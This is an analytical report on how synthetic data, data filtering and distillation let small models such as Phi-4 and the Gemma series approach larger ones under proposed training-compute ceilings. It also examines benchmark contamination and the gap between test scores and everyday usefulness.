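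The error can also go the other way, because some closed models are small. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's o4-mini probably took less than 10^25 FLOP to train. It scored 147 on the Capabilities Index in April 2025, about the same as the larger o3, and no open model in the table clearly passed it until Kimi K2.5, nine months later. Companies with the best methods and teacher models may be able to achieve more under a compute limit than open developers have.

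### Whether a short lag means a cheap ceiling

Even if models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP stay within a few months of rivals trained with up to 100 times as much, a ceiling could delay progress by more than those few months. The models have not kept up entirely on their own, or entirely without using more compute.

The open models that kept pace have been trained with increasing amounts of compute. DeepSeek went from 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for V3 to 9.7 × 10^24 for V4-Pro in 16 months, and Moonshot went from 3.0 × 10^24 to probably more than 10^25 in a year. A compute ceiling would have stopped that growth. However, the index scores of R1 and V3.2 show that a developer can keep improving its models for months with hardly any more compute, and GLM-5.3 shows that post-training can add a lot of capability.

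A second complication is that DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure excludes earlier research and experiments. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs made up 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's research spending on compute in 2024, 12.3 per cent of Z.ai's and 22.6 per cent of MiniMax's. If DeepSeek's share was in that range, its total research spending on compute, including V3's final run, was $25 million to $58 million. The final run probably accounts for a larger share of the computing operations performed than of the spending, since chips sit idle more often during experiments.

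The experiments behind a model like V3 make it cost more than its headline price, but they don't make a per-run compute ceiling more harmful, because small experiments would stay legal unless the law also restricted research. Such a ceiling would hurt research mainly if the benefits of some methods appear only in very large runs.

Developers with less compute also copy methods from those with more. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Google, which both have large amounts of compute, developed today's transformer-based language models, the scaling formulas and reasoning models. Several companies followed within months after OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that o1 took 4 × 10^25 FLOP, and DeepSeek-R1 took about a tenth of that. If nobody could train above the limit, developers would have no larger models to learn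 from.

But finding these methods didn't necessarily take huge training runs, even though rich companies found them first. Training the original transformer in 2017 took a tiny fraction of 10^23 FLOP. A shortage of compute can also push researchers towards efficiency. According to Fortune (2026), Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, told the World Economic Forum that the company had no "luxury to simply scale up compute" and had to concentrate on fundamental research. Epoch AI doubts that scarcity gives smaller companies an overall advantage, because larger ones can run more experiments, pay researchers more, and read the smaller companies' papers.

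Distillation is the most disputed factor in these models' performance. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training their models on Claude's answers, and says that MiniMax alone collected more than 13 million exchanges. Epoch AI estimates that these exchanges may have contained 100 billion tokens. That is very little compared with a pretraining run of 30 trillion tokens, but it is enough to matter in post-training, since developers have distilled DeepSeek-R1's reasoning into other models with only about 4 billion.

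The effect of training on a stronger model's answers is harder to estimate. When DeepSeek trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on R1's answers, the saving in pretraining compute was several-fold on GPQA and more than a hundredfold on MATH, which suggests that the gain depends heavily on the test. Epoch AI guesses, on weak evidence, that the saving across a broad range of abilities is several-fold, and doubts that it reaches tenfold. If it is fourfold, a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP and a strong teacher would have needed 2 × 10^25 FLOP without the teacher, twice the highest compute ceiling.

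Imitation may explain only part of these models' strength. The researcher Nathan Lambert argues that a model usually needs large-scale reinforcement learning on its own attempts to reason well across many kinds of task. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero to reason without a stronger model as its teacher. Some of the evidence of copying is also weak. For example, GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude, but Denain and Wu point out that it could have learned this from AI-written text on the web. Chinese models have also helped in training American ones. According to Fortune, Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for its Inkling model.

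If a law let developers keep using existing teacher models, as the draft treaty would, they could keep the several-fold saving in training compute but could not repeat the gains that come from getting a better teacher every few months.

The lag may also be longer on difficult work than on benchmarks. The figures of six or seven months for cyber tasks and furniture are consistent with this, though they come from later in the year than the four-month average. DeepSeek found that V4-Flash could match V4-Pro on reasoning if it had more time to reason, but not on factual knowledge or the most complex multi-step tool-use tasks. Both models came from the same company at the same time, and V4-Pro took nearly four times the pretraining compute, so the comparison suggests that extra reasoning can make up for less training compute better on some tasks than on others.

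Other results point the opposite way. On SWE-Marathon, a test of long programming tasks, Moonshot reports 42 per cent for Kimi K3 and 35 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. But K3 was probably trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and Moonshot said that it was still behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 beats Claude Fable 5 in Frontend Code Arena*. GLM-5.3 is a better example, because its pretraining probably took less than 10^25 FLOP. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each.

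## The Phi models: synthetic textbooks, high scores and everyday usefulness

Microsoft's Phi-4 would fit under a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, unlike any of the large open models in the previous section. It came out in December 2024 and has 14 billion parameters, all active for every token. Microsoft trained it on about 10 trillion tokens, which takes about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. In Microsoft's tests, it equals or beats Llama 3.1 405B on many reasoning benchmarks with about 1/45 of the training compute.

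Microsoft achieved this mainly by changing the training text. Language models generated more than half of Phi-4's training data, in the style of exercises, discussions and worked solutions. But Phi-4 does much better on science and maths benchmarks than with users, so it also shows how much high scores can overstate a model's everyday usefulness.

### From phi-1 to Phi-4

The first model in the series, phi-1, only writes short Python functions. *Textbooks Are All You Need* (Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes training it in four days on eight chips. Phi-1 solved 50.6 per cent of the HumanEval programming problems. StarCoder, an open programming model released a month earlier, solved 33.6 per cent with about 230 times as much training compute.

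| Model | Release | Parameters × tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-1 | June 2023 | 1.3 billion × 51 billion | 4.0 × 10^20 | 50.6% on HumanEval |
| phi-3-mini | April 2024 | 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10^22 | About level with GPT-3.5, according to Microsoft |
| Phi-4 | December 2024 | 14 billion × 10 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | 56.1% on GPQA, 80.4% on MATH |
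| Phi-4 Reasoning Plus | April 2025 | Phi-4 with further post-training | 8.4 × 10^23 plus post-training | 68.9% on GPQA |

Two other models came between phi-1 and phi-3-mini. Phi-1.5 kept phi-1's size but handled general language as well as code. Phi-2 had 2.7 billion parameters and, according to Microsoft's *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024), matched models 25 times its size trained on ordinary data.

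Phi-3-mini is the Phi model most relevant to the lowest compute ceiling, since its training used 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. If Microsoft's comparison with GPT-3.5 is fair, Phi-3-mini matched that model's quality with one thirty-fifth of the compute. It is also small enough to run on a phone.

Phi-4 was also cheap to train. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of language models, reports that training took 21 days on 1,920 H100s. That is about 970,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $1.9 million at $2 an hour.

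### How Microsoft made the text

For phi-1, the researchers began by filtering 35 billion tokens of public Python code and forum answers. Much public code teaches a beginner very little, because it only sets constants, arranges buttons on a screen or depends on missing files. The researchers had GPT-4 rate about 100,000 samples for educational value, trained a small classifier to predict the ratings, and used it to filter the rest, leaving about 6 billion tokens.

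The filter worked well by itself. A model with 350 million parameters levelled off at 12.2 per cent on HumanEval after training on 200 billion tokens of unfiltered code. A model of the same size reached 17.7 per cent after training on about 75 billion tokens of filtered code.

GPT-3.5 then wrote almost a billion tokens of Python textbooks and 180 million tokens of exercises with solutions. Adding the textbooks raised the small model's score to 20.1 per cent. The exercises made a much bigger difference. Seven hours of fine-tuning on them raised the full-sized model's score from 29 to 51 per cent.

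The main difficulty was getting the model to produce varied text. A model asked repeatedly for a Python textbook will keep writing nearly the same one, so the researchers gave each textbook its own topic and audience and restricted the function names in the exercises.

Phi-4's synthetic training data got its variety from human writing. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) describes 50 kinds of synthetic dataset, most of which start from "seeds", such as passages from web pages, books and code. A model turned each seed into an exercise, a discussion or a reasoning task, then criticised and rewrote its own draft. For programming, the researchers also had a model read existing code and write the instruction that might have produced it. They kept each instruction and its code only if code regenerated from the instruction closely matched the original.

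Phi's developers also collected questions from websites and had a model answer each one several times. If all the answers agreed, they dropped the question as too easy, and if none agreed, they dropped it as too hard or unclear. For the remaining questions, they treated the most common answer as correct.

Phi-4's final training mixture included almost 14 passes over its synthetic text and only 1.2 over its ordinary web text. Repeating text usually brings diminishing returns, but in Microsoft's smaller trials, 12 passes over the synthetic text gave better MMLU scores than 4 passes plus fresh web text.

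### Why such text might teach more per token

Human writing often makes the next token needlessly hard to predict. A person may work out a maths problem on scrap paper and then put the answer in the first line, so a model trained on that text has to predict the answer without the steps that lead to it. A language model writes each token based on the ones before it, so its solutions show steps that another model can follow.

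Abdin and colleagues also argue that a model recalls a fact more easily in the style in which it learned it. If a fact appears only in forum posts, the model will assign it a low probability in a chat with a user. Rewriting the post as an explanation makes the fact easier to retrieve in a chat.

Synthetic text can't fully replace web text. Microsoft trained a 13-billion-parameter model on synthetic text alone and compared it with phi-3-medium, which was trained on both synthetic and web text. The synthetic-only model scored 12.1 points higher on HumanEval and 4.9 higher on MATH, but 14.8 points lower on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. Using rewritten web pages for half the training cut the TriviaQA gap to 7.7 points. Textbook-style writing seems to teach methods well but leave out many facts.

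### How much of the gain comes from the teacher

Li, Bubeck and colleagues (2023), in *Textbooks Are All You Need II*, compared three versions of phi-1.5. The version trained only on filtered web data beat every existing model of its size, so filtering explains some of the performance. But it solved under 3 per cent of the school maths problems in GSM8K. A version trained without web data solved 40.2 per cent, and one trained on both web data and text written by a larger model solved 44.6 per cent. Nearly all the gain in maths therefore came from the larger model's text.

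Yet the Phi models sometimes outscore the models that generated their training data. Phi-1 beat GPT-3.5 on HumanEval by 50.6 to 47 per cent, even though the textbooks and exercises GPT-3.5 wrote for it contained many errors. Phi-4 beat GPT-4o by more than five points on both GPQA and MATH. Abdin and colleagues take this as evidence that their methods go beyond distillation.

That is plausible, because Microsoft put more work into each training example than goes into a single answer from the teacher. Voting among several attempts removes many mistakes, and running code removes others. People also contributed something the teacher couldn't, since Microsoft found human-written questions substantially more effective than synthetic ones. Measuring the teacher's share properly would require repeating the whole recipe with a weaker model as the writer.

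Phi-4's recipe relied on models such as GPT-4o, whose training compute is far above the ceiling that Phi-4 fits under. Phi-4's synthetic text and web rewrites come to about 580 billion unique tokens. A teacher with 100 billion active parameters would need about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP to generate them, which brings the total, including Phi-4's own training, to 9.6 × 10^23 FLOP. Discarded drafts and rejected answers could easily take it past 10^24. On a plain reading of the draft treaty, none of the compute used to generate text would count, but under a rule like the European Commission's, which includes private synthetic data, Phi-4 might well be illegal at the middle ceiling.

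### High scores and lukewarm users

Epoch AI has collected scores on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, together with ratings from the preference votes on Chatbot Arena:

| Model | GPQA Diamond (%) | Preference rating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 31 | 1,275 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 49 | 1,343 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 54 | 1,340 |
| Phi-4 (December 2024) | 57.5 | 1,258 |
| o3-mini, high effort (January 2025) | 77 | 1,363 |
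| Gemma 3 27B (March 2025) | 43 | 1,363 |

GPQA questions offer four answers, so guessing scores 25 per cent. Phi-4 scored far above that and the 2023 version of GPT-4 barely above it, yet voters slightly preferred GPT-4. Google's Gemma 3 27B, a small open model, scored 14.5 percentage points below Phi-4 on GPQA, but its rating from voters was 105 points higher, which means winning about 65 per cent of the votes between the two.

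Microsoft's own results show a similar gap. Its researchers wrote a private test, PhiBench, with original questions on a wider range of skills, such as debugging code and finding errors in proofs.

| Test | Phi-4 | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 56.1 | 40.9 | 50.6 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 80.4 | 73.0 | 74.6 |
| PhiBench (Microsoft's private test) | 56.2 | 58.7 | 72.4 |
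| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 63.0 | 80.0 | 84.8 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 3.0 | 9.9 | 39.4 |

Phi-4 leads on the two public tests of science and maths. On the private test, it scores slightly below GPT-4o mini and 16 points below GPT-4o, even though Microsoft used that test to guide Phi-4's development.

Abdin and colleagues report several weaknesses in Phi-4. It has trouble following a required table format or style, because its synthetic data focused on questions and reasoning. It sometimes invents a biography for a made-up name and can conclude that 9.9 is smaller than 9.11. It gives long, overworked answers to simple questions, and Microsoft tuned it more for single questions than for conversation. Most of these faults would annoy someone using it as an everyday assistant, but a multiple-choice science test would reveal hardly any of them.

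Phi-4 is better than its SimpleQA score suggests. Before post-training it almost never declined to answer, so Microsoft trained it to decline questions it would probably get wrong. That lowers the score, because some of its guesses would have been right, but it makes the assistant more trustworthy. Abdin and colleagues suggest that a search engine would help with facts, but it might help Phi-4 less than other models, because Phi-4 came last of five models in a test of answering questions from retrieved documents.

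### A new test to catch memorised answers

Contamination is one possible reason for such gaps. A model can score well from memory if its training data includes test questions or close copies of them. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) looked for this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* by commissioning a new version of GSM8K, called GSM1k.

Human writers produced the problems without using language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones that needed the same number of steps. Other people solved every problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded any problem where the two answers differed. After a further audit, they dropped more problems so that the answers in both tests were similar in size. Of 2,108 problems, 1,205 remained.

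The new test had to be as hard as GSM8K for a lower score on it to be meaningful. People shown four GSM8K problems and one new one identified the new one 22 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent expected by chance. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems or 4.4 new ones. GPT-2 and another model, both trained on data that predated GSM8K, did about equally well on both tests.

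Most leading models also scored about the same on the two tests. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new one at almost every size and release. Phi-2 lost about 6 points, and the largest drop for any model was about 8. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the old questions tended to lose more, which suggests that some had partly memorised them. This relationship accounts for only about a third of the variation, so memorising was probably not the whole cause.

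Despite the 6-point drop, Phi-2 still solved about half of the new problems, roughly as many as Llama 2 70B, which has more than 25 times as many parameters. Contamination made Phi-2 look better at arithmetic than it was, but most of its score reflected real skill.

### Contamination, targeted data or narrow skill

Developers can raise a score without leaking a single question, by making training data that resembles the test. The best evidence of this in the Phi series comes from phi-1. A search for long runs of shared words found no real copies of HumanEval problems in its exercises. Gunasekar and colleagues then used a looser measure of similarity to divide the 164 test problems:

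| HumanEval problems | phi-1 | phi-1 retrained without the closest matches | StarCoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71 with a close match in the exercises | 81.7% | 74.6% | 57.7% |
| 93 without one | 26.9% | 32.3% | 29.0% |
| All 164 | 50.6% | 50.6% | 41.5% |

StarCoder's scores here come from a version given a helpful prompt. On the problems without a close match, phi-1 does no better than StarCoder, so its whole lead comes from problems like those it had practised. Yet retraining without the closest matches left its overall score unchanged, and removing 40 per cent of the exercises lowered it only to 45.1 per cent, so phi-1 had learned how to do a certain type of exercise and not just memorised answers.

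The researchers also had a separate team write 50 deliberately odd problems, with GPT-4 marking the solutions. Phi-1 scored 52 per cent and StarCoder 51, a lead of one point compared with 17 on HumanEval, although Gunasekar and colleagues say that phi-1 did much better on these problems too. Equalling a model trained with 230 times as much compute is still remarkable, but HumanEval alone would have overstated phi-1's advantage.

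Microsoft's best defence of the later models is a test on new questions. American students sat the AMC 10 and AMC 12 mathematics contests in November 2024, after the team had collected all of Phi-4's training data, so contamination can't explain the model's results on them. The three final candidates for Phi-4 each averaged more than 89 points out of 150, and Phi-4 outscored much larger models, including GPT-4o. GPQA also uses original questions, written to keep their answers off the web.

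However, the contest results don't rule out targeted training data as an explanation for Phi-4's high scores. MATH consists of problems from earlier contests of the same kind, and Phi-4 was trained on huge numbers of maths questions. Microsoft's screening for leaked questions doesn't settle the matter for other tests either. It removes training text that shares long runs of words with a test, but Abdin and colleagues admit that it can miss rephrased questions. This is a particular risk when training data is made by rewriting web pages as exercises, as some of Phi-4's was.

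The evidence fits a different explanation for each model's scores. Contamination probably inflated Phi-2's arithmetic score somewhat, and phi-1's HumanEval lead came from training aimed at similar tasks. Phi-4's skill in maths and science is real, but it doesn't extend to everything an assistant has to do.

Training on targeted data is legitimate in itself. Beren Millidge's *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* (2025) defines high-quality data as data aligned with the tasks developers care about. A developer who cares about conversation and following instructions could make synthetic text for those tasks instead, and Microsoft was confident that this would fix Phi-4's trouble with instructions. But someone has to foresee each need, and users ask for things that nobody planned for.

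### What preference votes miss

The votes are also flawed, because they reward style and depend on what people happen to ask. If most questions are easy, a model's skill in graduate-level physics will rarely affect the result. Epoch AI's table gives Gemma 3 27B and o3-mini the same rating, though o3-mini scores 34 points higher on GPQA and would clearly be more useful to a chemist with a hard problem.

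A judge may also prefer a convincing invented answer to one from a model that declines to guess. Developers can train a model to win a judge's approval, just as they can train for benchmarks. Phi-4's post-training included hundreds of thousands of pairs of answers in which GPT-4o had chosen the better one. This raised its score on ArenaHard, a test judged by a GPT-4 model, from 66.5 to 75.4, while its score for following exact instructions stayed at 63.

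Despite its low rating, Phi-4 is probably much better than the GPT-4 of 2023 at answering well-defined maths or science questions. But its results on PhiBench and IFEval, like the voters' ratings, indicate that it is less capable in general use than its science scores suggest. Epoch AI likewise warns that small open models are more likely to be optimised for particular benchmarks, so they may lag further behind in real use than their scores imply.

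### Whether clean data matters less in larger runs

If better text mainly helped small models, the Phi recipe would stop helping somewhere below the higher compute limits. In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern with models trained on images and captions. Keeping only the best tenth of the data helped in short training runs but hurt in long ones, because the model saw the same examples too many times.

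Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto found the same for language in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026). They took 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and applied five filters that kept between 2 and 50 per cent of the text. Their smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did worse when trained on the raw text than on four of the five filtered versions, even after 100 billion tokens of training. Models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did best when trained on the raw text. Large models could also learn from documents whose words the researchers had shuffled, since words like "France" and "Paris" still appeared together.

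However, Mohri and colleagues project that training on all 240 trillion tokens of their Common Crawl collection would beat training on a standard filtered version only at around 10^30 FLOP, which is 100,000 times the highest ceiling. They base this projection on experiments with up to 10 billion tokens of raw text, and they expect filtering to stay important wherever compute is scarce.

DCLM-Baseline, a heavily filtered public dataset, keeps about 1 per cent of Common Crawl and still has 3.8 trillion tokens. Under the 20-to-1 rule, a training run of 10^24 FLOP needs 1.8 trillion tokens, and a run of 10^25 would go through the dataset about one and a half times. Earlier research cited by Mohri and colleagues found that returns begin to diminish after about four passes. Developers under any of the three ceilings could therefore be selective about their training data.

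It is less clear how much they would gain. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's site, combined training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years. Newer data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. But the largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, a ten-thousandth of the lowest compute ceiling, and the researchers suspect that clean data matters less to larger models. The experiment also did not test synthetic data.

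Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites data filtering as an example of an improvement that may lose its value as compute grows. A limit on training compute would keep developers at the scales where filtering still helps.

Methods for making synthetic text are still improving. *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026) reports better results from synthetic textbooks organised as whole books. *QVAC Genesis III* (2026) describes research in which choosing new examples according to the student model's performance beat generating them all in advance, though only in fine-tuning. The draft treaty could restrict this kind of work, but text that already exists would be much harder to take away. The *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025) says Microsoft reused Phi-4's synthetic data to train a smaller model, Phi-4-mini, and other developers could do the same with any public collection.

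## The Gemma models: training small models on the outputs of larger ones

Microsoft trained Phi-4 partly on text written by larger models. Google's Gemma models learn from a larger model in more detail. At every position in the training text, the larger model (the teacher) gives a probability for each token that could come next, and training moves the smaller model's (the student's) probabilities towards the teacher's. Google has released four generations of Gemma since 2024, all with public weights.

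### Matching probabilities instead of words

Ordinary pretraining has one right answer at each position, the token that actually came next. The loss is −log P_S(that token), where P_S is the student's probability. Distillation replaces the single right answer with the teacher's whole distribution, P_T. Google's report *Gemma 2* (2024) gives the loss as:

−Σ P_T(x) × log P_S(x)

The sum runs over every token x in the vocabulary, and it is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

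Suppose a training sentence begins "For breakfast she had a bowl of" and continues with "cereal", and that only four words are possible:

| Next word | Teacher | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|---|
| cereal | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| porridge | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| soup | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| gravel | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Ordinary loss | – | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Distillation loss | – | 1.07 | 2.06 |

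Both students give "cereal" the same probability, so they have the same ordinary loss, even though student B gives "gravel" a 30 per cent chance. Their distillation losses differ after this single sentence. Ordinary training would also lower student A's sensible probability for "porridge", because this sentence happened to contain "cereal" instead, and only other sentences in which somebody eats porridge would raise it again.

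Gemma 3's vocabulary has 262,000 tokens, and using the teacher's full output would mean handling a probability for every token at each of several trillion positions. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Google instead sampled 256 tokens at each position, favouring those with high teacher probabilities. It set the probabilities of all other tokens to zero and rescaled those of the sampled tokens.

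### What distillation added to Gemma 2

Google trained two versions of a 2-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens each, one from scratch and one distilled from a 7-billion-parameter teacher. The distilled version averaged 67.7 on three benchmarks, compared with 60.3 for the version trained from scratch.

Training the student took about 6 × 10^21 FLOP in both cases. For distillation, the teacher also had to process all 500 billion tokens, at two operations per parameter per token, which added 7 × 10^21 FLOP. The distilled model therefore took more than twice as much compute, not counting the teacher's own training.

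A second test in *Gemma 2* gives a rough idea of the compute-equivalent gain. It measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. A distilled model with 400 million parameters reached 17, the same as a model with 1 billion parameters trained from scratch. If both were trained on the same number of tokens, distillation cut the smaller model's training compute by a factor of 2.5. But with the compute for running the 7-billion-parameter teacher included, the smaller model took nearly three times as much compute as the larger one.

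The next table shows the second and third generations of Gemma. The compute figures cover only the student's pretraining.

| Model | Parameters × tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Distilled in pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.6 billion × 2 trillion | 3.1 × 10^22 | Yes |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9.2 billion × 8 trillion | 4.4 × 10^23 | Yes |
| Gemma 2 27B | 27 billion × 13 trillion | 2.1 × 10^24 | No |
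| Gemma 3 1B | 1 billion × 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10^22 | Yes |
| Gemma 3 4B | 3.9 billion × 4 trillion | 9.3 × 10^22 | Yes |
| Gemma 3 12B | 11.8 billion × 12 trillion | 8.5 × 10^23 | Yes |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion × 14 trillion | 2.3 × 10^24 | Yes |

Gemma 3 4B comes just under the lowest ceiling and Gemma 3 12B just under the middle one.

### Gemma 3 and Gemma 4

Google calls Gemma 3 4B competitive with Gemma 2 27B, which took about 23 times as much compute. The scores support that for maths but not for knowledge:

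| Test | Gemma 2 27B | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 27B | Gemini 2.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 55.6 | 75.6 | 89.0 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 34.3 | 30.8 | 42.4 | 64.7 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 56.9 | 43.6 | 67.5 | 79.1 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 9.2 | 4.0 | 10.0 | 44.3 |

On MATH, Gemma 3 27B nearly equals Gemini 2.0 Pro, one of Google's large commercial models at the time, but it answers less than a quarter as many of the factual questions. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (2026) reports the same pattern for distillation late in pretraining. Distillation doesn't explain all of the improvement over Gemma 2, because Google also changed the post-training, which now included reinforcement learning on maths problems with known answers.

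The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (July 2026) says little about training. It describes pretraining as similar to Gemma 3's, with data up to January 2025, but gives no token counts and doesn't mention distillation by name. The main post-training change it announces is a thinking mode, in which the model reasons in writing before it answers.

| Test | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 4 2.3B | Gemma 4 12B | Gemma 4 26B (3.8B active) | Gemma 4 31B |
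|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 42.4 | 43.4 | 78.8 | 82.3 | 84.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | 67.6 | 60.0 | 77.2 | 82.6 | 85.2 |
| AIME 2026 (contest maths) | 20.8 | 37.5 | 77.5 | 88.3 | 89.2 |
| Terminal Bench Hard (computer tasks) | 4.0 | 3.0 | 18.0 | 14.0 | 36.0 |

The AIME contest took place a year after the pretraining data ends, so pretraining can't have included the questions. But the Gemma 4 models had the thinking mode and Gemma 3 did not, so these scores can't show how much a teacher contributed.

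In June 2026 the 31-billion-parameter model had a preference rating of 1,451 on Arena, the successor to Chatbot Arena. The top-rated model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, had 1,508 and would be expected to win about 58 per cent of votes between the two.

The 31B model's pretraining would pass 10^25 FLOP only with more than 54 trillion tokens, almost four times as many as Gemma 3 27B was trained on. The mixture-of-experts model, with 3.8 billion active parameters, would need 44 trillion tokens to reach even 10^24 FLOP. Unless post-training was very large, an assistant that scores 82 on GPQA Diamond probably fits under the middle ceiling, as long as compute spent on any teacher model doesn't count under the law.

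### Other ways to learn from a teacher

Matching probabilities requires access to the teacher's internals, but a less demanding method uses only the text the teacher generates. DeepSeek used this method for the smaller models released with *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), fine-tuning existing open models on R1's written reasoning. The training set had 800,000 examples, according to the model card cited in *LLM Encoder vs. Decoder* (2025).

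*Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) compares these models with others of the same size and family that had learned from only about 1,000 worked solutions:

| Size and training set | MATH | GPQA | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, small set | 43 | 18 | 7 |
| 1.5 billion, DeepSeek's set | 82 | 40 | 40 |
| 32 billion, small set | 87 | 60 | 37 |
| 32 billion, DeepSeek's set | 91 | 60 | 83 |

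The small model needed the large training set on every benchmark. A thousand examples were enough for the 32-billion-parameter model to match DeepSeek's model on GPQA, which suggests that it already had the scientific knowledge and only needed to learn to reason through the problems. AIME has few questions, so small differences in AIME scores mean little.

This kind of distillation takes very little compute. Training a 32-billion-parameter model for one pass over 4 billion tokens of R1's reasoning requires about 8 × 10^20 FLOP. The draft treaty's cap on post-training is more than a hundred times that.

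Meta made its smallest Llama 3.2 models by pruning larger ones (removing the less useful parts of a trained network) and then distilling to repair the damage. According to NVIDIA's *Model Information* page for the 1B model, Meta used the outputs of the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models as targets for each token, on up to 9 trillion tokens. A pruned model keeps some of the larger model's parameters as well as learning from its outputs, so inspectors might reasonably treat its training as further training of an old model. The 3B version, at about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP, would then exceed the post-training cap.

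In both methods the student learns from text that it did not write. In use, it continues from its own words, mistakes included, and the training text never showed how to recover from those mistakes. On-policy distillation deals with this by having the student write the answer and the teacher grade each token. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, give a common form of the grade:

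log(P_T / P_S)

Both probabilities are for the token the student chose. If the student gave it 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.1, the grade is −1.8, and training makes the token less likely in that position. If the teacher gives it 0.9, the grade is +0.4 and the token becomes more likely.

Alibaba uses both kinds of training in turn for its small models. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the student model first trains on answers that teacher models generated, then generates its own answers, which a teacher model scores.

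Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own attempts, but it typically gives one grade for a whole answer. In on-policy distillation, the teacher grades every token. In the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba compared the two methods on an 8-billion-parameter model. The model scored 74.4 on AIME 2024 after 1,800 GPU-hours of on-policy distillation, compared with 67.6 after 17,920 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's comparison on a 32-billion-parameter model also favoured distillation.

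The tenfold reduction in compute covers only the student model's training. Alibaba had first put the flagship models it used as teachers through four stages of post-training, including reinforcement learning.

### When a teacher is worth its cost

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, worked out when distillation pays. They trained students and teachers with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters, on up to 512 billion tokens, and fitted a formula for the student's loss. With the usual approximations, the full cost of distilling one student is:

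C ≈ 6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens, and S and T denote the student and the teacher. The first term is the compute used to train the student, the second is the compute used to run the teacher on the student's text, and the third is the compute used to train the teacher.

Whether Gemma 2 9B fits under a fixed compute limit depends on which computation is counted. Google describes its training as distillation from the 27B model. Training the 9B model took 4.4 × 10^23 FLOP, running the 27B model on the training text took about the same amount, and training the 27B model took 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. The first two together fit under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, but all three total 3 × 10^24.

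Busbridge and colleagues found that ordinary training always gives a lower loss than distillation for the same total compute if the developer has no teacher and wants only one model. Distillation gives a lower loss when the teacher already exists or will have other uses, but only up to an amount of student training that rises with the student's size. Beyond that, ordinary training catches up, because a student with unlimited data can learn as much as its size allows from the text alone, and a teacher's errors only hinder it.

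These results may understate the value of distillation for assistants, because they measure only how well the student predicts text like its training data. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, found that distillation improved benchmark scores and the prediction of unfamiliar kinds of text more readily than it improved the prediction of text like the training data.

### Why a stronger teacher can make a worse student

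Busbridge and colleagues fitted a formula in which the student's loss is the teacher's loss plus an imitation gap. The gap shrinks as the student gets larger or trains for longer. It grows as the teacher improves, because a better teacher's probabilities depend on patterns that the student can't reproduce.

As a hypothetical example, if a better teacher had a loss of 2.2 instead of 2.4, but the imitation gap grew from 0.2 to 0.5, the student's loss would rise from 2.6 to 2.7. The effect depends on the difference in learning ability between teacher and student, which comes from training as well as size. A teacher no bigger than the student can therefore be too strong if it has trained for much longer.

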